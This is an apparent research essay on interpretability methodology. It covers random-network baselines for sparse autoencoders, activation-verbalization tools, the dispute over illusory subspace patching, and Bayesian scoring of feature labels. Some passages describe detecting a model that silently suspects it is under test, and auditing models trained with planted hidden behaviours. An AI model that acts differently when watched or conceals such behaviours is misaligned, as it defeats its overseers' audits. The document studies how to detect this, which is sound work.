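Most of the sampled features from random networks responded to a single word or fragment, which explains much of the result. In one random network, a feature fired on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Another fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the company Stark Raving Solutions, but its label wrongly described it as detecting people or things with authority over something.

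### Structure that random networks inherit from text

It would be wrong to conclude that the SAE invented these features. "Stark" really is in the text, and the activations really do record it. Heap and colleagues show with a small calculation why random layers needn't destroy such structure. Suppose the input x is a mixture of a few active features z out of many, plus some noise:

x = D·z + noise

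Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

W·x = (W·D)·z + W·noise

Multiplying by W gives a mixture of the same few features, with new directions W·D. An SAE can therefore find the features after the multiplication much as it could before. Language has this kind of sparse structure, since most words and concepts are absent from most sentences. Random networks may also add some sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured noise through a small random network, the output was nearly as easy to describe with a few active features as the output for structured data. They leave open whether the preserved or the added structure matters more in language models.

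Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests only whether training produced a feature. If a feature fires on "papers" in both networks, that description of it is still true, but we can't infer that training produced it. The trained network may still rely on a feature it would have had without training, and the comparison doesn't show whether it does.

Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took the examples that activate it most and calculated the entropy of how the activation was divided among different tokens. This entropy is higher for a feature that fires on many different words. The average entropy rises from layer to layer in trained networks, while in random networks it is generally lower and shows no such rise. Only trained networks had features that fired on many different words and whose labels still predicted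 their activation well. An analyst looking for something the network learned could start with those features.

Label scores can sometimes distinguish trained from random networks too. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which they did so for single-layer transformers, and a 2024 study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess data lacks the structure already present in text, because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

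### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but kept part of the SAE at or near random values. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They tested three versions: one with the directions fixed at random values, one with the encoder's weights fixed at random values, and a "soft-frozen" one in which each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The rest of the SAE trained normally in each case.

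If the usual tests detect whether an SAE has found the right features, these restricted SAEs should do much worse. The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives results for two of the tests. The first measures how much of the variance in the activations the SAE explains. The second swaps feature values between two cities, such as Paris and Tokyo, to see whether the model then places Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city.

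| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing one fact | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

On label scores, where guessing gives 0.5, the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Another test used the single feature that best identified a concept, such as the language of a text. The SAE with random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of features, because among tens of thousands, some will match almost any concept by chance.

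The abstract says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this is fair only for the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction that training favours. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows for a lot of learning. The fully frozen versions are better null models. They did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, but still well enough to show that a respectable score on these tests doesn't require learned directions.

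In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known random directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another SAE found only 3 of the 3,200. The failure to recover true directions therefore depends heavily on the type of SAE, but the share of variance explained does not reveal it. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

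### When several explanations fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar". The paper distinguishes four ways a finding can go wrong. Estimation error means that the result depends on the sample, the random seed or an uncorrected search, and ordinary statistics can address this. Misspecification means that no explanation of the permitted kind fits the network well. A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when, for example, a probe can read a concept and the analyst reports that the network computes it. Comparing against null networks reveals many of these mismatches. Non-identifiability, which the paper considers the deepest problem, means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.

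Its example is a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To find out which units produce the output, an analyst tests each candidate set of units by switching off the others.

| Candidate explanation | Network runs normally | Input 0, analyst forces A to 1 | Input 0, analyst forces B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
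| Only A matters | correct | correct | wrong |
| Only B matters | correct | wrong | correct |
| Both matter | correct | correct | correct |

In normal running, all three candidates predict the output perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two simplest are tied and both are wrong. Only the forced values in the last two columns show that both units can affect the output. The right experiment is easy to find here, but in a large network, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

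Suppose the analyst switches off B and the output does not change. This result may be very surprising, and it rules out the idea that only B matters. But it is equally probable whether both units matter or only A does, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 1 and the analyst should not shift belief from one to the other. A score for the label "A computes the output" would credit that label with information that supports only the broader claim "A is enough".

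The problem also occurs outside toy examples with built-in duplicates. The paper cites exhaustive studies of small networks, including random ones, that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. It recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, state which alternatives remain open, and either narrow the kinds of explanation they allow or test the network with more varied questions. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. This would cover the first pass of a surprise ranking, as long as nobody treats its top entries as established.

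### Tools that describe activations in words

Some newer methods skip features and have a language model describe activations in ordinary English. A null network is less useful here, because the describing model can write fluent text about anything. It is more important to check how much of the description someone could have guessed from the input alone.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods, Patchscopes and LIT, on questions that earlier work had used to evaluate them. For instance, a model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the method has to name the currency from the model's activations. Patchscopes inserts one token's activations into a second copy of the model and lets it complete a prompt. LIT trains the second copy to answer questions about the activations of a whole text.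 The baseline was the same model given only the text and the question, without the activations.

| Average accuracy | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

On average, neither tool did better than the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and had an ordinary model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method did about as well as LIT or better on four of the six kinds of question. A tool could therefore score well by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

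Li and colleagues tested whether the tools' answers came from the target model or the describing model. They first trained only the target model on biographies of invented people, which included details such as favourite foods and sports, and the tools got every answer wrong. When they instead trained only the describing model on the biographies, it answered 12% to 50% of the questions correctly, although the target's activations couldn't have held the answers. Lucky guesses explain part of this, because each question had at most ten possible answers, but the guesses came from a list that only the describing model had been trained on.

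### Oracles and natural language autoencoders

Later tools are better, and their developers know about this problem. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on questions about what a model would do later in its reasoning, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. This and other changes raised the average score on their own set of tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. In a test of explaining why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning, an earlier oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5 when given activations from the last 50 tokens and 1.26 when given only the final activation. The higher score beat Qwen3-8B's own answers from the full text. Bauer and colleagues say that oracles still often invent details, and that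 in many settings reading the model's written reasoning gives the same insight.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to turn an activation h into a description z, and another to turn z back into an activation ĥ. Both learn to minimise the squared error

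‖h − ĥ‖²

In the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models, the round trip preserved 60% to 80% of the variance. Five tests also showed the descriptions becoming more informative during training, but the researchers note that a model given the full input would probably do well on all five. NLAs produce false claims about the input at a substantial rate, especially about specific details, so their developers read the descriptions for recurring themes.

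Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation, not that it correctly says what the activation does in the network. An experiment by Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives an idea of how well identification alone can reconstruct activations. They trained a model to reconstruct Qwen3-8B's activations from the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it captured 64% of the variance. The natural language autoencoder they compared it with captured about 80%, and its descriptions contained, on average, a run of 11 tokens copied from the text.

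The same objection applies to a more important use of NLAs, detecting when a model suspects a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluations than on real conversations, and less often after the team made the evaluations more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state recording how artificial the prompt looks would vary in the same way. Someone who read only the transcripts might also distinguish evaluations from real conversations fairly well, so the NLA result should be compared with how well such a reader does.

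Bazzani and Mossing ran a comparison of this kind on three other questions: a blogger's age group, the period of a piece of prose, and the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen3-8B answered better from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text itself, under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. This suggests that its activations hold information that it can't report when asked. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone. The NLA's training also began with descriptions written by another strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the NLA may have learned from Sonnet how to guess a writer's background. A fairer baseline would be Qwen3-8B trained on the same descriptions and then given the text.

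Predicting behaviour is a harder test and matters more to an auditor. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether an edit to a prompt would change what a model does, for example, whether a model would still misstate a function's range if the function's parameters were called a and b instead of max and min. The researchers made each edit and measured the outcome. They counted a claimed effect as true if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. According to Bazzani and Mossing, several tools that read activations, including NLAs, predicted these outcomes no better than a baseline given only the transcript.

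As of December 2026, these tools are most useful for suggesting explanations that someone can check by other means. During training, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions kept referring to the user's supposed native language, even before any obvious cue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they later found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. The training data confirmed the explanation, which an investigator might also have guessed from the transcripts alone.

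The background model used to score a description should include what the best available reader can infer from the input text. Suppose an NLA correctly says that a writer's native language is Korean, one of nine possibilities. The description carries 3.2 bits of information if the background model gives all nine equal probability, but only 0.7 bits if a strong model reading the essay had already given Korean a 60% chance.

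Descriptions are most informative when a reader couldn't infer them from the text. Researchers have trained models to keep a secret word that doesn't appear in the prompt, and an activation oracle identified the word 47% of the time. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case and kept the cases in which at least eight agreed. In those cases 94% of the answers were right, but they made up only a fifth of the total. If a reader of the prompt would have thought 20 words equally likely, each correct answer provides 4.3 bits of information.

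## Causal tests and the dispute over subspace patching

A probe can show that a network's activations contain information even if the network never uses it. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and watch the output. If a feature only accompanies the real cause of an answer, overwriting it should not change the answer. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that even researchers who find features by correlation, for instance with SAEs, often use interventions to judge whether the features are meaningful. Researchers who do this assume that the altered state is realistic for the network, and Grant and colleagues point out that this assumption often goes untested.

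### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching seems to satisfy that assumption better than forcing a feature to ten times its maximum, because it uses only values the network itself has computed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate patching with an example about landmarks in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The analyst runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of one component, such as a layer, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

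A component can hold many features, so researchers often patch a single direction, or a small set of them (a subspace). Write b for the activations in the current run, s for the saved ones and v for a direction of length 1. Then

patched activations = b + (s·v − b·v)·v

Here s·v measures how far s points along v. The patch replaces b's value along v with the saved run's value and changes nothing at right angles to v. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains v so that the patch produces the desired output as reliably as possible.

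### A patch that works by an unused route

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction that the network doesn't use. Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into three numbers and then into an output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The network copies its input to its output through h₃. The component h₁ is called disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The component h₂ is called dormant because it could affect the output but is zero for every input.

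Suppose the current input is 1 and the saved run had an input of 5, so b = (1, 0, 1) and s = (5, 0, 5).

| What the analyst patches | Patched activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The halfway direction is v = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two runs differ by 2.83 along it, so the patch adds 2.83·v, or (2, 2, 0). That difference comes entirely from h₁, but the patch changes h₁ and h₂ equally, and the output does depend on h₂. No input to this network makes h₂ equal 2. An analyst who saw only the output would conclude that the halfway direction carries the input just as h₃ does.

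### Names and landmarks in GPT-2

The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went shopping, John handed the milk to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 (the part of the layer that contains its neurons) seemed to contribute almost nothing.

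Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal in that MLP and in the residual stream just after layer 8. The residual stream is the running total to which every component adds its output. Without a patch, the model gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. The table shows the average percentage of this advantage, measured in log odds, that each patch removed. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above that the wrong name is more likely.

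| Patch | MLP: preference removed | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Everything at that place | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect of patching the direction depends on a part of it that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues therefore call this direction an illusion. In the residual stream, the effect remains after removing the corresponding part of the direction and also when patching the whole activation, and they accept that direction as faithful to the model.

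The tests used names and sentence patterns that DAS had not seen in training, so memorised names don't explain the result. DAS also found a direction, with an even stronger effect, after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers. Because patching works even in this null network, a working patch in this MLP is no evidence that training put a name-position feature there.

In GPT2-XL, a larger model, patching a single direction in an MLP could make the model place a landmark in the wrong city. Again the effect vanished without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. This may explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues had found. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention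 on one direction. Such an intervention could work by a dormant route, so a successful edit doesn't reveal where the model stores the fact.

Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common because components often communicate through the residual stream, past several MLPs that are not involved. They argue that each of those MLPs probably contains a direction that seems to carry the information.

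### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions are common, but object to calling them illusions. Their best argument is that removing the disconnected part also discredits explanations that both sides accept.

In the three-number network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. But h₁ is not the only disconnected direction. Raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 also leaves the output unchanged. The direction of h₃ therefore splits into a disconnected part and a remainder:

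(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

If the analyst patches with the remainder alone, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. h₃ has then lost 80% of its effect, so it would count as an illusion.

The same calculation for the halfway direction gives 2.6, so h₃ does worse on the test than the direction the test is meant to expose. However, Makelov and colleagues' code first stretches the remainder to length 1. The remainder then gives an output of 5 for both directions, and both pass. Stretching therefore makes h₃ look better, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make h₃ look even worse. With or without stretching, the test fails to pick out the halfway direction in the example that illustrates the illusion. A real MLP has hundreds of outputs instead of one, so a direction can still fail the stretched version there, as the one in GPT-2 did.

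Wu and colleagues also argue that we should generally expect faithful directions to have disconnected parts, because at least three-quarters of the dimensions of an MLP's activations in GPT-2 Small are disconnected, and natural variation between inputs can occur in those dimensions.

They add that one network can have several correct descriptions. Described along different axes, the three-number network computes x − x + x. The halfway direction carries the first x, another direction cancels it, and h₃ carries the last. Patching the halfway direction with x′ gives x′ − x + x = x′, as it should. Makelov and colleagues make the same point about their own example, but answer that in a real model, such a redescription would have to mix the activations of different components, which appear to do different jobs.

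The reply's objections to the experiments vary in strength. Wu and colleagues say that a patch that changes 4.2% of answers has found nothing. They note that moving a model from 50.5% to 50.25% confidence would remove half of its preference. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a job, so three patches of this size would be enough to change the answer. The objection about landmarks is stronger. Each direction was trained on one pair of facts and not tested on others, so DAS may only have learned to return the other prompt's answer. The reply does not discuss the MLP with random weights.

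### Later measurements

Grant and colleagues, who include Potts, a co-author of the reply, take a middle position. They show that several common interventions, including DAS, push activations away from their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway. They stress that a hidden pathway undermines the claim that the network normally uses a direction, but not the claim that the direction can control the output. Adding a term to DAS's training kept patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy, but they have no general way to tell which shifts are harmful.

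In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off shows whether a patch relied on them. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes ran mainly through planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their normal range. When they had to choose between "is" and "are", the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%. In GPT-2, penalising abnormal activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%.

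DAS evidently uses a hidden route when one is easy to find, but models may contain few of them. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied on neurons outside their normal range, which favours Wu and colleagues. The main exception came when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B. About 30% of its successes on "is" and "are" then showed signs of a hidden route. Their check detected 80% to 94% of planted cases with abnormal neurons, but at most 2.6% of those where each neuron stayed in its normal range and only the combination was unusual, so more than 0.8% of the standard patches may have used hidden routes.

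*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares patching a trained direction with patching the whole state at the same site, meaning a word or phrase at one layer. Across six small models, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews that contained a verb such as "cherished". Patching the verb's whole state at layer 10 moved the verdict about 9% as much as swapping the entire review did, while patching the trained direction moved it 86% as much. With the model's attention held fixed, the direction's effect fell to 9%, so it had worked mostly by changing what the model attended to.

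Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of the excess to DAS's usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. But comparing a direction's effect with the whole state's can't settle the dispute. The suspect MLP direction in GPT-2 has a far larger effect than the whole MLP, but the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% versus 123.6%). In the three-number network, the halfway direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that calling an effect an illusion remains a matter of interpretation.

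As of December 2026, researchers have not agreed on a test for a hidden route. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole state beside every learned effect, which takes only a few extra runs of the model. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for analysing the models that score answers during training, already flags patched activations that lie far from normal. It labels them pernicious if the patch has at least a tenth of the original effect, so almost any unusual patch that works will get the label. Distance is also a poor guide. The library's measure did better than chance in some of Liu and Chen's tests and worse in others. By two other common measures, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway on the pronoun task tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did.

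### Unstated expectations about mechanisms

Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name positions and got nearly the same numbers. Patching the residual stream changed about 70% of answers, and patching the MLP changed 4%. The two sides therefore agree about the measurement but disagree about what a network is likely to contain.

At least two accounts fit the MLP results. The MLP may play no part in the task, and the patch creates a new route, or the MLP may hold two signals about name position that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Both accounts predict that patching the trained direction has a clear effect and that patching the whole MLP has almost none. Because of this non-identifiability, which also arose earlier, the results should not shift an analyst's belief from one account toward the other.

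Makelov and colleagues explain why they prefer the account in which the MLP plays no part. They expect a task to involve few components, think strong signals that cancel almost exactly are rare, and treat the boundaries between components as real. Wu and colleagues expect networks to spread a variable over many neurons, with no preferred set of axes, and would regard a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure". Neither group assigns probabilities to these views.

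Calculating a surprise score requires those probabilities. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that the MLP carries name positions, and expects DAS to find a working direction 90% of the time if the MLP does carry them and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Finding a working direction then provides 2.9 bits of information and raises the analyst's belief to 67%, a Bayesian surprise of 1.3 bits. Another analyst thinks DAS nearly always finds something, and expects success 90% of the time in both cases. The same result then provides 0.15 bits and leaves that analyst's belief unchanged.

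Tanyel and Ayvaz's data suggest that the second analyst is closer to the truth. At 4,630 sites, patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. DAS still found a direction with a significant effect at 4,300 of them, or 93%. An analyst who knows this rate gains only 0.1 bits from hearing that DAS succeeded at such a site. The median effect was only 4% of the effect of swapping the whole input, so a large one would still be informative. The rate comes from small models and mostly grammatical tasks, so it may not hold elsewhere.

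A background model can include a base rate like this directly, but it can't include the choice between an idle MLP and cancelling signals. De Bie's constraints describe a table of activations, and both accounts are compatible with the same table. The analyst would have to list the possible mechanisms, give each a probability and state what each predicts for experiments that nobody has run yet. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose one such experiment, looking for ordinary inputs that open the hidden routes without any patch. Someone who thinks the routes are latent in the network should consider such inputs more likely to exist than someone who thinks the patch creates the routes.

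## Discounting the score for the chance that a finding is wrong

Information content treats a finding as certain. If an analyst gives a label a 1% chance of being right, learning that it is right provides 6.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a label given a 50% chance. The 1% label therefore ranks far higher by information content. But the analyst learns only that a label passed a test, and among labels that pass the same test, the least expected are the most likely to be wrong.

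Suppose both labels pass a test with a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds on the expected label go from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%. The odds on the unexpected label go from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. The unexpected label therefore ranks first even though it is still very probably a misreading.

### Scoring the change in belief

De Bie replaces conditioning with a Bayesian update for patterns that are only probable, such as those found in a sample. The analyst adopts the distribution with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old one, of all the distributions that fit the new information.

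An analyst can treat a label in the same way, after one addition. The background model describes a table of activations, so the analyst has to add the label as a separate claim with its own probability. If that probability is p before the tests and p′ after them, the corrected score is

score = p′ · log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) · log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

This is Bayesian surprise, with p′ calculated from the tests' error rates instead of from someone's stated belief. If the tests could never be wrong, a pass would make p′ equal to 1, and the score would be −log₂ p, the original information content.

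The discount reverses the ranking of the two labels above. The one that started at 50% scores 0.56 bits, and the one that started at 1% scores 0.18 bits. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the score peaks at 0.89 bits for labels that start at about 17%. Labels the analyst already believed score low because the analyst's belief changes little, and very implausible labels score low because a single test of this strength can't make them credible.

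### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An analyst gives the label "this feature represents reasoning" a 20% chance of being right. The label passes the first test, a contrast, if the feature is clearly more active on reasoning text than on ordinary text. Right labels pass 95% of the time. Half of the wrong labels belong to features that respond to words common in reasoning text, and these also pass 95% of the time. The other half belong to unrelated features and pass 5% of the time, so 50% of wrong labels pass overall.

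belief after the contrast = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.19 / 0.59 = 32%

The corrected score is about 0.06 bits. An analyst who assumed the label was correct would have recorded 2.3 bits, nearly 40 times as much.

The second test is a search for counterexamples. Suppose that 90% of right labels survive it and 10% of wrong ones do.

belief after both tests = (0.19 × 0.9) / (0.19 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1) = 0.171 / 0.211 = 81%

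The score is now about 1.2 bits, measured from the original 20%. The step from 32% to 81% is 0.73 bits by itself. Adding the earlier 0.06 gives 0.79 bits rather than 1.2, because divergences measured from different starting points don't add. The analyst should therefore always score from the belief recorded before the first test.

The 10% also has to hold for the wrong labels that remain at the second test. By then, 95% of them belong to features that respond to cue words, because the contrast has removed most of the others. A counterexample test that is good at exposing unrelated features but poor at exposing the cue-word features would do much worse here than it does on average.

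### Where the error rates could come from

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists the Bayesian merits of an explanation as its prior probability, its accuracy (the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true) and its precision (how concentrated its predictions are). Updating an analyst's belief in the explanation also requires the probability of the same data if the explanation is false. Few interpretability studies measure this probability, because doing so requires cases where the right answer is known.

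Some neurons provide such cases, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* started from correct or best-fitting labels for neurons in image and language models, then damaged them in two ways. It made labels too narrow by removing half of the inputs they covered, and too broad by adding random inputs until they covered twice as many. The table shows how often each scoring method gave the damaged label a lower score.

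| Scoring method | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of strongly activating inputs that fit the label | 99% | 0% |
| Precision: share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron | 46% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, on a mix of top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, on all inputs | 99% | 99.9% |

An analyst who reads the top examples and confirms that they fit the label is checking recall. If a neuron responds to pets, all its top examples also fit "animals", so this check has a likelihood ratio of 1 against labels that are too broad. Correlation on top and random inputs, the method OpenAI used for GPT-2's neurons, misses 40% of these labels, so its ratio against them is at most 2.5, even if it accepts every correct label. The weak methods do worst on neurons that rarely fire, and SAE features are trained to fire rarely. Broadening the labels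 to real categories instead of random inputs gave almost the same results.

Tests with planted features are another source of evidence about errors. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from known features, some of them correlated or nested. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used a version with 16,384 features to audit tests from the SAEBench suite. One test trains a classifier on data with a misleading association, such as every doctor being male, and measures how much of the association disappears when the analyst switches off the features linked to it. When the test switched off many features at once, sparse autoencoders that had recovered the planted features better got lower scores. This method can't measure how often automatic labels are wrong, because artificial features have no meaning in words.

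Researchers can plant something with a meaning by training a language model, called a model organism, to have a hidden behaviour. They then test whether a tool finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small language models. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the behaviour appeared about equally often. They then trained further models to imitate the outputs of the original models. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the originals and 16.3% of the time in the imitators. The rate among imitators ranged from 5.6% to 28.9%, depending on how the original model had been trained.

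An error rate measured on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore not apply to another, let alone to behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* also says it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways. It would make sense for this score to use the range of error rates across those models instead of an average.

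Szablewski and colleagues also estimated false alarms by judging a tool's output on one model against the behaviours planted in others, and found a very low rate for activation oracles. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours, includes a measure closer to a hit rate. A language model that knows the true behaviour judges whether each output of a tool is strong evidence for it. The same judge could be used to estimate a false alarm rate if it also rated outputs against behaviours that the audited model doesn't have.

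Attempts to plant a behaviour in a model can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required each AuditBench model to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only 7 of 13 models met these preregistered criteria. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, the tool may not be wrong.

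Answers supplied by another language model are a poor substitute for planted ones. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined a model's feature descriptions that had scored zero because they didn't match the automatic label. The describing model was really mistaken in only about 27% of these cases. The automatic label was poor in 43.5%, and the judge was wrong in 11%.

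An analyst can test a claim about what a feature does to the output by running the intervention and comparing the result with the prediction. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, did this for single SAE features in four models. When switching off a feature had an effect, predictions from the model's gradients (its sensitivity to small changes) got the direction right in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from how the feature's activation varied with the output on ordinary prompts were right in only 17% to 35%. This second method can score below 50% because it often predicts no change, for instance when a feature never fires at the last token, the only one the method reads.

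Guo and colleagues also prove that ordinary prompts can't settle such claims in general. Let F(x) be the output for activations x, let x₁ be the activations on one observed prompt, and let ζ be a direction at right angles to every difference between observed activations. Then the function

F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

gives the same output as F on every observed prompt but responds differently to a push along ζ. Any statistic calculated from those prompts has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two functions, however striking it is. This matters in practice because nearly all of a typical steering edit in their experiments lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. They had at most eleven prompts in each group, so more varied prompts would narrow the gap.

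Null networks can supply the false alarm rate only for the claim that training produced a feature. They take little compute, since according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* some need only a single pass through the model and 20 are enough for a p-value below 0.05. But a null network has learned nothing, so it can't be used to measure how often a test mistakes one learned feature for another.

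### Picking the top of a long list

If the starting belief and both error rates are right, even the first entry in a ranking of a million labels will not look better than it is. Of 1,000 labels that each start with a 20% chance of being right, about 211 would pass both tests in the example, and 171 of those (81%) would be right. A label tested alone that passes both tests has the same 81% chance of being right.

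Errors in the inputs tend to inflate the highest scores. Suppose 1,000 labels each have a true score of 0.5 bits, but the estimated scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. The highest estimate will typically be about 1.15 bits. If the analyst measures that label again on new data, its score will fall back to around 0.5 bits.

Benchmarks of SAEs already show this pattern. Chanin trained four closely related types of SAE from three random starting points each and scored them on 34 measures. On nine measures, each starting point produced a different winner. Chanin could confidently distinguish the differences between types from chance on only seven measures. A researcher who ran the comparison once would still have found a winner and might have built on it.

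Running many tests and reporting only the best result has a larger effect. Suppose an analyst tries 20 versions of the counterexample test, and a wrong label has a 10% chance of surviving each one. If the versions are independent, a wrong label has an 88% chance of surviving at least one. If the analyst reports only that success, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to at most 1.14, so belief should rise from 32% to at most 35%, instead of 81%.

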